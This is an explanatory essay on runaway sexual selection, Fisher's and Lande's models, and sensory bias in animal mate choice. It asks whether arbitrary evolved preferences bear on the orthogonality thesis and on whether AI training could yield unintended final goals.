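# Runaway sexual selection and arbitrary mate preferences as evidence about the goals of optimized systems

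## Mate choice, arbitrary preferences and the orthogonality thesis

Many animals prefer mates with conspicuous traits that can make survival harder, such as long tails, bright colours or complex songs. Biologists have disagreed since the nineteenth century about why these preferences evolved. According to one theory, runaway sexual selection, a preference and the trait it favours can push each other to extremes even if the trait brings no advantage except in attracting mates. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that if evolution gave animals preferences that serve no further purpose, training an AI system might also produce goals that nobody intended. Whether the biology supports that conclusion depends on how mate preferences evolve and how closely AI training resembles evolution. It also depends on what "arbitrary" means, since the word has at least three senses in this debate.

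### Darwin and Wallace on the peacock's train

The standard example is the Indian peafowl. The male, the peacock, has a train of very long feathers that lie over the tail and end in iridescent eyespots, and he spreads and shakes it in front of females. The train seems hard to explain by natural selection, the process by which heritable traits become more common because their bearers survive and reproduce better. It takes material to grow, and it seems likely to attract predators and hinder escape. Charles Darwin wrote to the botanist Asa Gray on 3 April 1860 that small details of structure often made him uncomfortable, and that the sight of a peacock's feather "makes me sick!"

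Darwin's solution was a second process, sexual selection, which depends on success in obtaining mates. It occurs when members of one sex, usually the males, drive off their rivals, or when members of the other sex choose among them. An ornament is a trait, such as the peacock's train, that makes the other sex more likely to choose its bearer. A mate preference is a heritable tendency to choose mates with certain traits over others.

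In the chapter *Birds (Continued)* of *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin credited birds with "a taste for the beautiful". He argued that females alter the males of their species by mating with the most attractive, just as a breeder alters poultry by selecting the handsomest birds, and that the change can go on "to almost any extent, compatible with the existence of the species". His evidence was uneven and came largely from keepers, breeders and travellers. A naturalist at the Cape of Good Hope reported that the female widow-bird disowns a male who has lost his long tail feathers. At the Vienna zoo, a silver pheasant lost his place with the females after his plumage was damaged, although his rival may have won by force. Sir R. Heron, who bred peafowl for many years, found that his hens liked one old pied cock so much that they gathered at the trellis of his pen and refused a black-winged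 peacock. When Heron shut the favourite in a stable the next year, the hens courted the rival. This is good evidence that peahens choose, but weaker evidence for a heritable preference, since the same hens changed their preference within a year. Darwin also included contrary testimony from the poultry breeders he consulted, who did not believe that hens choose cocks for their plumage. One was convinced that hens almost always prefer the most vigorous and defiant male.

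Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, at first accepted Darwin's account of ornament but rejected it from about 1876, as Davis and Arnocky recount in *Darwin Versus Wallace* (2022). In *Darwinism* (1889), he explained ornament entirely by vigour and saw no need to suppose that peahens had a sense of beauty. He held that plumes grow out of surplus health and strength, so their display is the main outward sign that a male is mature and vigorous, and attracts females for that reason.

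Wallace also argued that female preference for ornament would make no difference to which males prevailed. Only a small fraction of young birds survive each year, and the survivors are those best able to feed, hide and raise young. If the most ornamented males are not also the fittest, they die out whatever females prefer. If they are the fittest, natural selection already favours them, and a preference for ornament is "altogether superfluous". In the book's preface, he presented this position as "pure Darwinism", more faithful to natural selection than Darwin's own.

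The first half of the dilemma depends on what "fittest" means. Biologists now define fitness as the expected number of offspring, which depends only partly on survival. Suppose half of all short-trained males live long enough to breed, and each of these fathers two chicks. Their fitness at hatching is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Suppose only three in ten long-trained males live to breed, but each of these fathers four chicks because females prefer him. Their fitness is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the long train spreads. A strong enough preference can therefore spread a trait that reduces survival. Darwin, however, could not explain where such a preference comes from. In a passage that Davis and Arnocky quote, he wrote that we can no more explain why bright colours give pleasure than why certain flavours and scents are pleasant.

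Later theories fill that gap in different ways, and Davis and Arnocky group them by whether they descend from Wallace's view or Darwin's. In the theories on Wallace's side, the female can learn something useful about the male from his ornament, for instance that he is a good provider or carries genes for good health. Darwin's side includes the runaway process, which the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher proposed in the early twentieth century, and sensory bias, in which the preference is a by-product of senses that evolved for other tasks. Unlike Wallace, modern theorists on his side accept that females choose, and they disagree with Darwin only about what the choice is for.

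It is hard to establish what females prefer, even in peafowl. The philosopher Hugh Desmond reviews the field studies in *Sexual Selection, Aesthetic Choice, and Agency*. An early one found that males with more eyespots mated more often. Two others reached opposite results on train length. A Japanese team then watched a population of 75 to 104 peafowl for seven years and found no feature of the train that predicted mating success. A later experiment partly reconciled these findings. Ordinary differences in eyespot number had little effect, but males that had 20 eyespots removed mated far less. When experimenters covered the coloured parts of the eyespots with stickers, mating fell almost to zero. Peahens evidently reject abnormal trains. They also choose some normal males far more often than others, for reasons that remain unknown.

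### Three senses of "arbitrary"

Calling the peahen's taste arbitrary can mean three different things. An invented species, the lantern finch, illustrates the differences. Males have a patch of red feathers on the throat, and females prefer the males with the largest patch.

The preference is *uninformative* if the size of the patch predicts nothing useful about a male except his attractiveness to others. Males with large patches are then no healthier than the rest, hold no better territories and father no hardier chicks. A female who chooses one of them gains only sons with large patches, whom the next generation of females will prefer. Desmond uses "arbitrary" in this sense for traits that are desirable because others desire them. An uninformative preference need not lower fitness, since attractive sons may bring the female more grandchildren. Biologists can test whether a preference is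 uninformative by checking whether patch size correlates with health, parental care or the survival of offspring.

The preference is *path-dependent* if the same process, started slightly differently, would have fixed a different one. In the finch example, before the females had any settled taste, a few more of them happened to like red than yellow, and the preference for red spread to them all. If a few more had liked yellow instead, every female would now prefer yellow. The ideal test would be to put the same founding stock on twenty similar islands and see whether females on all of them had the same preference after some thousands of generations.

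The preference is *unconstrained* if almost any trait could have become its target, such as a brown patch, a bald crown, a harsh cough or a limp. Showing that many different outcomes were possible requires evidence from a wide range of starting points and conditions. When Desmond writes that the runaway process could in principle make even the "ugliest" trait desirable, he moves from the first sense to this one. That claim needs separate evidence, because a trait can carry no information and still be one of only a few that the species could have come to prefer.

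A preference can be arbitrary in one sense and not in another. Suppose that lantern finches eat red berries and their eyes have evolved to pick out red. Finches on all twenty islands may then come to prefer red patches, although the patch reveals nothing about the male. That preference is uninformative but not path-dependent. Suppose instead that the finches get both red and yellow pigment from food, and that only well-fed males can grow a large patch of either colour. Finches on some islands come to prefer red and on others yellow, but on every island the preferred patch shows that a male feeds well. That preference is path-dependent and informative, and it is constrained because red and yellow are the only options. Finally, suppose that the light in each forest determines which trait stands out and is preferred, and that forests vary so much that nearly any trait can be preferred somewhere.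 Small accidents at the start then don't affect which trait is preferred, so the preference is unconstrained without being path-dependent.

Darwin's own position does not fit neatly under any single sense. Desmond argues that in some passages Darwin ranked the tastes of different species as if a common standard of beauty existed. If peahens respond to such a standard, their preference may be far from accidental even if it is unrelated to a male's vigour, and other species with sharp enough senses might converge on the same preference.

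### The orthogonality thesis

Mate preferences may be evidence for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go together with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". His examples include an AI whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that aims to make as many paperclips as possible.

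The thesis depends on a narrow definition of intelligence. Bostrom uses the word to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense. The same reasoning applies to morality. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a system might excel at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to fully understand them. Bostrom allows some weak exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complex goals, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

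Discussions of the thesis often run together three claims of different strength:

- **Possibility.** An agent with a given pairing of intelligence and goal could exist.
- **Ease.** That agent would be no harder to build than an agent with equal intelligence and some other goal.
- **Likelihood.** The methods by which people actually make intelligent systems have a substantial chance of producing that agent.

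Bostrom asserts only the first claim. In a footnote he says that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal might be difficult in practice. He denies the second claim as a general rule, since he expects an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand to be easier to create than one with human-like values. On the third, he thinks one can sometimes predict a system's goals from its origin. A digital copy of a human brain, for example, might inherit human motives. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* likewise argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible, both as mathematical idealisations and as physical systems.

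*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the orthogonality thesis to mean that success in training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This follows from possibility alone, because a guarantee fails if even one exception can occur, but it does not show how often exceptions will occur. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attacks the separation of intelligence from values and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved in organisms that had to survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This objection bears mainly on how likely intelligence and values are to separate, since a link that evolved in animals need not hold for every possible mind. Mate preferences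 are relevant to the objection because they also evolved, and on Darwin's account some of them have no connection with what the animal needs to survive.

### The argument from mate choice to AI goals

The argument that links the two subjects has four steps.

1. **Selection is an optimizer.** An optimizer is a process that tries out many variants and keeps those that score better on some measure. In evolution the measure is fitness. This step raises the question of whether fitness is a definite target at all when the preferences of one sex help to decide which males of the other are fit.
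2. **Selection fixed arbitrary preferences.** Two questions test this step. Do preferred ornaments signal anything besides attractiveness? If they do, the preferences are not uninformative. Would evolution reach the same preferences twice? If it would, they are not path-dependent, and a narrow range of outcomes across many species would count against the idea that they are unconstrained.
3. **AI training is similar to selection in the relevant respects.** Training adjusts the internal numbers of a model again and again so that its outputs score better on a chosen measure. The test here is whether anything in training does the work that mate choice does in evolution, where choosers and chosen change together.
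4. **So trained systems can acquire arbitrary goals.** Researchers can examine this conclusion directly, by asking whether AI training produces arbitrary preferences in the models that now exist.

The argument treats a mate preference as the animal counterpart of a final goal. This comparison is natural in that a peahen presumably has no idea of grandchildren, so she does not seek out a splendid male as a means to having many. But it is also loose, because a final goal in Bostrom's sense guides planning, and Darwin thought it improbable that the peahen consciously deliberates.

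The "can" in the last step could mean that arbitrary goals are possible or that they are likely. One clear case of an optimizer that produced an arbitrary goal would establish that they are possible, but to support the claim that they are likely, such cases would have to be common in evolution and the resemblance in the third step would have to be close. "Arbitrary" must also keep the same meaning from the second step to the fourth. If lantern finches prefer an uninformative red patch because their eyes evolved to find red berries, their preference shows that selection can produce a taste with no further use, but it is no reason to expect two nearly identical training runs to end in different goals.

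## The view that mate preferences can be arbitrary: Fisher's process

Darwin explained the male's ornament by the female's taste, but he took the taste for granted. R. A. Fisher tried to explain the taste too. He argued that animals' tastes evolve just as their organs do, so a preference becomes common if the females who have it leave more descendants. Under some conditions, these females leave more descendants only because other females prefer their sons, and the preference then doesn't indicate that a male is better in any other way. Fisher made this argument in words, in a 1915 essay and at more length in a 1930 book. The biologists Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick first confirmed that it could work in the early 1980s, using two different mathematical models.

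### Fisher's argument

Suppose that among the invented lantern finches, males with slightly wider red patches also find slightly more food, and that both traits are heritable. A female who happens to prefer wider patches has chicks that feed a little better, so her preference spreads. This is ordinary natural selection, and at this stage the preference is informative. Fisher thought that choice would begin with traits that are easy to see. In his 1915 essay, quoted in *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* (Bailey and Moore, 2012), he describes the choosing animal's mind as fixing on "conspicuous points which readily attract attention".

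Once many females share the preference, wide-patched males have a second advantage, because they get more mates. A female who chooses such a male gains through her sons, who inherit the wide patch and attract more mates too. This gain doesn't depend on food, so the patch can grow past the width that goes with good feeding, and then past the width that starts to get males killed. Females who choose males with the widest patches will still have the most grandchildren, as long as the extra matings outweigh the deaths.

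Her daughters and sons both inherit her preference, although the sons never use it. As a result, genes for wide patches and genes for preferring them occur in the same birds more often than chance would predict. In a simplified example, each finch carries one copy of each gene. Half of all finches carry a wide-patch gene, half carry a preference gene, and at first the two are unrelated. A female with the preference gene is three times as likely to accept a wide-patched male as a narrow-patched one, so 75 percent of these females mate with wide-patched males. Females without the gene mate at random, so 50 percent of them do. If chicks inherit each gene from either parent with equal chance, 53 percent of chicks with the wide-patch gene also carry the preference gene, compared with 46 percent of chicks without the wide-patch gene.

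That difference is a genetic correlation, and because of it, whenever wide-patched males out-reproduce the others, they also pass on more than their share of preference genes. Veller, Muralidhar and Haig (2020), in *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection*, compare the preference gene to a "greenbeard", a hypothetical gene that gives its bearers a green beard and also makes them help others who have one. A female with the preference gene favours males with wide patches, and those males are more likely than others to carry copies of the same gene. The correlation arises even if the two genes are on different chromosomes. The simplest reason, as Veller et al. point out, is that a wide-patched male is especially likely to have had a choosy mother and a wide-patched father, and so to have inherited one gene from each.

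Fisher concluded that ornament and preference would advance together, faster and faster, until something stopped them, and he called this a runaway process. Biologists now use "Fisher process" for any joint evolution of ornament and preference that works through this genetic correlation, and "runaway" only for cases in which both speed up.

Fisher expected one of two checks to end a runaway. The ornament might become so dangerous that the deaths it caused offset the extra matings it brought. Or so many males might die before the breeding season that the survivors all found mates easily, which would leave the preferred males with little advantage. He thought that a check had already taken effect in most living species, and that the most extravagant plumage had evolved in sudden spurts separated by long periods of relative stability. He did not claim that his theory could predict where a given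 spurt would end.

Fisher also answered Wallace's objection that heavy mortality among the young would swamp any effect of female choice. If 99 in 100 chicks die before growing a patch, and the width of the patch they would have grown doesn't affect which ones die, then wide-patched survivors keep their whole advantage over narrow-patched ones. Monogamous birds were harder for Fisher to explain, because many of them have ornaments even though a male with only one mate cannot gain much by being popular. He suggested that preferred males might mate earlier in the season, when fewer of them have died, or find a new mate sooner if the first one dies. He admitted that measuring these advantages would take detailed field study.

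### Lande's model

Fisher's verbal argument does not establish whether the process speeds up or dies away. Each increase in the ornament makes the preference genes more common but also causes more deaths, and the outcome depends on which grows faster. Lande's 1981 model made it possible to compare the two. In *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, Mead and Arnold count 20 later models built on the same framework.

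Lande assumed that many genes, each with a small effect, influence both the ornament and the preference. Males mate with as many females as will have them and contribute nothing but sperm. Every female mates, and the number of young she raises does not depend on whom she chooses. Five quantities describe the population:

- *z* is the average size of the ornament among males.
- *y* is the average preference, measured as the ornament size that a female likes best.
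- *G* is the heritable variance of the ornament, or how much males differ in it for genetic reasons.
- *B* is the genetic covariance of ornament and preference, or how far the genes for the two go together. In principle, a researcher could estimate it by breeding from many males and checking whether those whose sons have large ornaments also have daughters with a taste for them.
- *b* is the force of selection on the ornament. If *b* is 0.2, a male whose ornament is one unit above average leaves about 20 percent more offspring than the average male.

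In each generation the averages then change as follows:

change in *z* = *Gb*/2

change in *y* = *Bb*/2

The first equation is the standard rule for selection on a heritable trait. Selection can act only on existing genetic differences, so the response is proportional to *G*. The 2 is there because only males show the ornament, so selection acts only on fathers, who supply half of the genes.

The second equation contains no direct selection on the preference, because a female with an unusual taste lives as long and lays as many eggs as any other. The preference changes because the males who succeed through their ornaments also carry preference genes, which they do not express. If *B* is zero, those males carry an average set of preference genes, and *y* does not change, however strong the selection on *z*. Dividing the second equation by the first gives *B*/*G*, the change in the preference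 per unit change in the ornament, so the population moves along a straight line with slope *B*/*G* on a graph of *y* against *z*.

Movement stops when *b* is zero, which happens when the mating advantage of a larger ornament balances the harm it does to survival. This is one equation with two unknowns, *z* and *y*, so a line of points satisfies it, which biologists call the line of equilibria. For any ornament, however harmful to survival, some average preference would hold it in place. Females do equally well with any preference, so nothing in the model favours one point on the line over another. This assumes that choosing doesn't reduce a female's survival or the number of eggs she lays. If it does, the line can shrink to a single point.

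### A worked example

Let the ornament be the width of the lantern finch's patch, in millimetres above or below the width that is best for survival. That best width is then 0, and a negative number means a narrower patch. Lande and Arnold (1985), in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*, give a general formula for *b* under weak selection. If each female has a fixed ideal and her interest falls off gradually on either side of it, suitable numbers turn the formula into

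*b* = (*y* − *z*)/25 − *z*/100

The first term is female choice, which pulls the average male towards the females' ideal, *y*. The second is survival, which pulls him back towards 0. For each millimetre of distance, female choice pulls four times as hard as survival. Setting *b* to zero and multiplying by 100 gives 4(*y* − *z*) = *z*, so the line of equilibria is *y* = 1.25*z*. At equilibrium, the average male's patch is four-fifths of the way from the best patch for survival to the patch that females like most.

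Suppose a population starts with males at the survival optimum, *z* = 0, and females who prefer patches 5 mm wider, *y* = 5, with *G* = 1 and *B* = 0.4. In the first generation *b* = 5/25 = 0.2, so the patch widens by 0.1 mm and the preference rises by 0.04 mm. The population moves along the line *y* = 5 + 0.4*z* and settles where this line meets the line of equilibria, at about *z* = 5.9 and *y* = 7.4. If the females initially prefer patches 5 mm narrower than the optimum, the population settles at *z* = −5.9 and *y* = −7.4.

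With *B* = 1.5, the first population moves along *y* = 5 + 1.5*z* instead. It starts above the line of equilibria and its path is steeper than that line, so the population never meets it.

| Generation | *z* and *y* if *B* = 0.4 | *z* and *y* if *B* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 5 | 0 and 5 |
| 1 | 0.1 and 5.04 | 0.1 and 5.15 |
| 100 | 4.8 and 6.9 | 12.9 and 24.4 |
| 200 | 5.7 and 7.3 | 34.2 and 56.3 |
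| 300 | 5.8 and 7.3 | 69.3 and 108.9 |

When *B* is 0.4, the force of selection shrinks by 1.7 percent per generation and the population gradually stops evolving. When *B* is 1.5, the force grows by 0.5 percent per generation. After 300 generations the average patch is about 7 cm too wide, an excess greater than the width of a finch's throat. The survival curve behind the formula shows that one of Fisher's checks would have taken effect much earlier. In the stable population, the average male survives about 84 percent as often as a male with the ideal patch for survival. In the runaway population, the figure is about 43 percent after 100 generations and 0.3 percent after 200. Lande's equations do not track the number of birds, so this low survival does not stop the runaway in the model.

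In general, runaway requires *B*/*G* to exceed the slope of the line of equilibria, here 1.25. This is demanding because a genetic correlation, which is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, cannot exceed 1. If the heritable variance of the preference is 4, *B* = 1.5 means a correlation of 1.5/√(1 × 4) = 0.75, while the stable case, *B* = 0.4, needs only 0.2. If females' ideals vary only as much as males' patches, so that both variances are 1, *B* cannot exceed 1 and runaway is impossible.

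Runaway is much easier when preferences are relative rather than absolute. In the example, each female has a fixed ideal, which Lande called an absolute preference. He also considered relative preferences, in which a female wants a male who exceeds the current average by a certain amount, so the average male never catches up with what females want. With the other numbers unchanged, the formula becomes *b* = *y*/25 − *z*/100, the line of equilibria is *y* = 0.25*z*, and *B* = 0.4 is enough for runaway. How easily runaway occurs therefore depends on whether real females have a fixed ideal or compare males with each other.

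Lande treated *G* and *B* as constants, although mate choice itself generates *B*. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* reports simulations in which these quantities could evolve. In the runs with absolute preferences, the values did not meet Lande's condition in any generation between the 100th and the 10,000th. Mead and Arnold also think that stable outcomes may be the most common in nature, because they need less extreme genetic values. CSHL Press' *Evolution of Female Preferences*, a note to an evolution textbook, also treats a weak correlation as more likely.

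### Must the process settle at whatever others prefer?

A common doubt about Fisher's argument is that the process should stabilize at whatever preference already prevails. If the benefit of choosing a wide-patched male is having sons whom other females will like, a female should do best by liking exactly what other females already like.

In the stable case this is roughly right about the outcome but wrong about the reason. With *B* = 0.4 the population does come to rest, though the prevailing taste first moves from 5 to 7.4. On the line of equilibria, a male with a slightly wider patch gains in matings what he loses in survival, so his sons are worth as much as anyone else's. A female with a slightly unusual taste is therefore at no disadvantage. The population stays put because no taste has an advantage, not because of conformity, and it can still drift along the line by chance.

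In the unstable case the doubt is unfounded. As long as the population is above the line, males with wider patches than average have more offspring, so a female does better with a stronger preference than average than with an average one. Keeping the average patch 1 mm wider takes an extra 1.25 mm of preference. When *B* is 1.5, the average preference rises by 1.5 mm for each 1 mm that the average patch widens, because the genes for the two are inherited together. That is more than the 1.25 mm needed, so the pressure on males to have wider patches increases. Mead and Arnold compare the stable case to a ball resting in a valley and the unstable case to a ball perched on a ridge. They report that both cases occur in every model of this family, including models in which the ornament reveals a male's genetic quality.

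A preference can therefore be arbitrary without any runaway. Preferences in Lande's basic model are uninformative by assumption, because males contribute only genes and a wide patch indicates nothing except that a male's sons will be attractive. This is true of both the population that settles at 5.9 and the one that runs away.

Path dependence differs more between the two cases, and only the unstable one is fully path-dependent. When *B* is 0.4, the final preference is always about 1.5 times the initial one, so two populations that start close together stay close together. When *B* is 1.5, the unstable case, small initial differences become large. A population that begins with *y* = 0.1 has patches 10 mm too wide after about 650 generations, and one that begins with *y* = −0.1 has patches 10 mm too narrow.

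Lande's model offers no evidence that preferences are unconstrained. It assumes that a trait varies, that females can perceive it, and that they have heritable preferences about it. The equations would be the same for a red patch or a limp because they leave out everything that might make females unlikely to evolve a preference for a limp.

Lande and Arnold added a female version of the ornament to test whether its effect on females would limit the process, since daughters inherit their fathers' genes for wide patches and gain nothing from them. The line of equilibria stayed the same. If the preference genes have no direct effect on the ornament, the condition for runaway also stays the same, although selection against the ornament in females slows the runaway. If nearly the same genes shape the trait in both sexes, females at first evolve almost as far as males. In the stable case, they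 then slowly return to the form best for their survival.

### Kirkpatrick's model

Kirkpatrick's 1982 model gives a similar result with much simpler genetics. It has two genes, each with two variants. One gene determines whether a male has the ornament, and the other determines whether a female prefers males who have it. Each individual carries a single copy of each gene, as in the finch calculation above, and ornamented males are less likely to survive.

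Xu, Lerch and Servedio (2023), in *The Fisher process of sexual selection with the coevolution of preference strength*, work out when a male ornament spreads if all females prefer it. If the ornament reduces a male's survival by a fraction *s* and makes a female 1 + *a* times as likely to mate with him as with a plain male, it spreads when (1 − *s*)(1 + *a*) > 1, or equivalently when *a* > *s*/(1 − *s*). An ornament that kills one male in five therefore spreads only if females are more than 25 percent more likely to mate with ornamented males than with plain ones.

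If only some females have the preference, whether the ornament spreads also depends on how many do. Veller and his co-authors simulated a version in which each animal has two copies of each gene, as birds do. Males with two copies of the ornament gene survived 20 percent less often than plain males, and females with two copies of the preference gene were three times as likely to mate with them. The ornament gene began at a frequency of 5 percent. When the preference gene began at 25 percent, the ornament spread and the preference became more common, but when it began at 15 percent, the ornament died out and the preference declined. The early frequency of a preference can therefore decide whether the species ends up with the ornament, and the ornament's usefulness plays no part in this model. This is also why Fisher needed an initial advantage or some other push, because a preference that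 starts out rare cannot make a costly ornament spread.

This kind of model has no true runaway, because a male either has the ornament or lacks it. Once all males have it, females have nothing to choose between, and both the ornament and the preference stop evolving. In the simulations, the preference gene continued to spread only when the researchers let mutation keep producing males without the ornament. The line of equilibria also seems less robust than in Lande's model. Veller and his co-authors note that stable lines on which both genes keep two variants are typical of the single-copy version but absent from most two-copy versions.

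Xu and colleagues asked whether the strength of female preferences might itself undergo runaway selection. In the two-gene model, a stronger preference always displaced a weaker one as long as the ornament persisted. The advantage was so slight that replacement took close to ten thousand generations even under favourable conditions, and in populations of moderate size chance would probably outweigh it. In a model with many genes, like Lande's, preferences did not generally grow stronger without limit if survival was best at some intermediate ornament size. They could if a smaller ornament was always better for survival and the preference was strong enough at the start.

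### Runaway without a genetic correlation

In Lande's and Kirkpatrick's models, the preference changes only because it is genetically correlated with the male trait, which is a weakness if that correlation is small in nature. Bailey and Moore showed that experience can also change the preference, because in many species a female's taste depends on the males she has met.

Their main example is the field cricket *Teleogryllus oceanicus*. In some populations a mutation called *flatwing* leaves males unable to sing, so young females develop in quieter surroundings where the mutation is more common. Females who have heard attractive songs become choosier. The genes of the males around a female thus affect her preference, although she does not carry those genes.

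Bailey and Moore represent this effect by Ψ (psi), a number between −1 and 1 that measures how far a female's preference shifts for each unit of ornament in the males she encounters. Adding Ψ to Lande's equations changes the slope of the population's path from *B*/*G* to *B*/*G* + Ψ. The line of equilibria does not move, because it depends only on the balance of mating advantage and survival cost. Runaway is therefore possible with *B* = 0 if Ψ exceeds the slope of the line of equilibria.

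In the finch example with relative preferences, that slope is 0.25, so Ψ = 0.4 would be enough. With absolute preferences it is 1.25, which Ψ cannot reach, so some genetic correlation would still be necessary. A negative Ψ makes runaway harder. Estimates for different populations of the cricket range from about −0.6 to 0.4. Bailey and Moore found only three studies that had measured Ψ in connection with mating, so it is unclear how often Ψ is large enough to matter.

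Social experience could also start the process. Suppose wide patches have a small survival advantage and no female yet has a heritable preference for them. As patches widen, females grow up among males with wider patches, and if Ψ is positive, they come to prefer wider patches. Their choices then begin to create the genetic correlation Fisher described.

Without a genetic correlation, however, the runaway preference is not heritable in the usual way. The females' expressed preference has changed because the males around them have changed, while their genes for choosing have stayed the same on average. A female raised among narrow-patched males should therefore not show the full preference. The result still supports the claim that a preference can escalate without any useful purpose, but here the population as a whole maintains the preference, and no individual inherits all of it.

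A similar escalation can occur without mate choice. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* describes a model in which males use an ornament to intimidate rivals. This model also has a line of equilibria that can be stable or unstable. Fisher's feedback seems to need only a signal whose value depends on how others respond to it, and a response that changes along with the signal.

### Prum's aesthetic theory

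The ornithologist Richard Prum has built the broadest theory on these models. In *Coevolutionary aesthetics in human and biotic artworlds*, Prum (2013) argues that Darwin meant his talk of beauty literally. On this reading, animals choose mates based on what they subjectively perceive and judge, and their choices can produce "arbitrarily attractive traits" that give the chooser no advantage of the kind natural selection favours. Prum calls this aesthetic evolution and regards it as a distinct mode of evolution whose effects natural selection does not dictate. He considers most current work on mate choice "Neo-Wallacean" because it assumes that natural selection shapes preferences to pick out good mates.

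Prum's central concept is coevolution, in which two things repeatedly change each other. He contrasts a plant's flower with its root. Physics and physiology are enough to explain how a root takes up water. A flower works only if an insect or bird perceives it, evaluates it and decides to visit, so flowers and the tastes of pollinators have shaped each other. Bird sounds differ in the same way. A female judges a male's song, but no bird assesses the quality of an alarm call before taking cover. Prum thinks this is why people generally consider songs beautiful but not calls. He extends the idea to human culture and defines art as "a form of communication that coevolves with its own evaluation". Mozart's music changed what audiences could imagine music to be, and those new expectations influenced later composers. By this definition birdsong is art too, and the birds that sing and listen to it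 form what Prum calls an artworld.

Prum describes the process in Lande's and Kirkpatrick's models as the simplest account of how ornaments and preferences evolve, and as the modern version of Darwin's and Fisher's idea. He also calls it the "null model", meaning what biologists should expect when nothing else is going on, though others dispute that status. Prum interprets the models' line of equilibria as each population arriving at its own "standards of beauty", a phrase from Darwin. His 2017 book, *The Evolution of Beauty*, makes the same case for a general audience. In a passage quoted in WNYC's *Aesthetic Evolution In The Animal World*, he writes that animals can play "a distinct and vital role in their own evolution" through their choices.

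The models support only part of this. They show that ornament and preference can evolve together with no benefit to the chooser beyond attractive sons. They contain no term for subjective experience, and they would work equally well if females responded to wide patches as a thermostat responds to heat. A preference can also coevolve with a trait without being arbitrary. Prum himself says that flowers attract pollinators with signals associated with a valuable reward, so a bee's taste in flowers is informative about nectar even though flower and taste have coevolved. He also accepts that preferences for good mates can coevolve with the traits that reveal them.

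Prum's view differs from the Neo-Wallacean one in a testable prediction. He argues that if preferences track mate quality, ornaments and preferences should diversify much less between populations than they would if each population could settle on its own standard.

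## The view that preferences come from senses shaped for other tasks

Fisher's process needs an initial preference to start, and the theory of sensory bias explains where one could come from. It holds that females already respond to some colour, shape or sound because their senses and brains evolved for tasks such as finding food, avoiding predators or recognising their own species. When a mutation gives a male that feature, he attracts females who have never encountered it in a mate. The preference therefore predates the ornament, whereas in Fisher's process the two evolve together.

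In the lantern finch example, the birds' eyes evolved to pick out red berries, so the first male to grow a red patch attracts every female. The patch can therefore spread before a preference gene becomes common. Davis and Arnocky note that the Fisher process may then amplify the bias toward red.

The berries also maintain the preference, whereas nothing maintains it in Lande's model. A finch that lost her attraction to red would find less food, so selection preserves the attraction regardless of how it affects her choice of mate. Endler and Basolo (1998) point out that such a preference can evolve even if the male's ornament is not heritable and choosy females therefore don't gain attractive sons. Once females use the preference to choose mates, though, selection also acts on its costs and benefits in mating. If red males made bad fathers, selection might weaken the response to red or confine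 it to feeding.

### Bias, exploitation and drive

Biologists use several overlapping terms for this process. Sensory bias, or pre-existing bias, is the tendency in the female. Sensory exploitation is the evolution of male traits that stimulate the senses females already have.

Sensory drive, the broadest of the terms, also covers the effects of habitat. Suppose some lantern finches move into a dim forest where the berries are pale. Their eyes become better at finding pale objects, and females start to notice males with pale patches. These males do best if they display in the few sunlit gaps, where their patches are visible. There the finches encounter different food and predators, which changes selection on their eyes again. Endler and Basolo describe this as a cycle that can start at any point and treat bias and exploitation as parts of it.

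Some male traits imitate something that females respond to in another context. Biologists call this a sensory trap. Male fiddler crabs of the species *Uca beebei* sometimes build a mud pillar beside their burrows. Crabs crossing open ground tend to run towards upright objects and hide behind them, so a female looking for a mate is drawn to the pillar and ends up near its builder. This response helps crabs avoid predators, and it would exist even if no male had ever built a pillar.

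Alexandra Basolo proposed four conditions for showing that an ornament evolved through a pre-existing bias. First, males must have the trait and females must use it in choosing mates. Second, their ancestors must have lacked it or had only a primitive form. Third, the preference must be older than the trait. Fourth, the direction of the preference must be accurately predictable from some bias in the senses or brain. The third condition is the hardest to check because nobody can test the preferences of an extinct ancestor. Researchers present the ornament to living females of related species whose males lack it, then use the family tree to infer what the common ancestor preferred.

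### The túngara frog

The best-known case is the túngara frog, *Engystomops pustulosus*, common in Panama. Males call in choruses at night, and females choose among them largely by ear. Every call starts with a whine that falls from about 900 to 400 hertz in less than half a second. A male can follow it with up to seven chucks, harsh bursts of about 30 milliseconds. According to Ryan (2023), in *Sexual Selection and the Animal’s Mating Mind*, a single chuck makes a call about five times as attractive both to females and to a bat that eats the frogs. Males add chucks only when competing with other males.

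In 1990 Michael Ryan, James Fox, Walter Wilczynski and Stanley Rand traced one part of the preference to the female's ear. Ryan described their methods in an interview (Sridhar 2017, *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990*). He recorded calls from 54 males, Wilczynski measured which frequencies the females' ears responded to, and Fox simulated how strongly different chucks would stimulate them. A frog's inner ear has one organ for low frequencies and another, the basilar papilla, for high ones. In túngara females the basilar papilla responds best at about 2.13 kilohertz, which is lower than the main frequency of the average chuck. A chuck deeper than average therefore excites the ear more, and females do prefer deeper chucks, which larger males produce.

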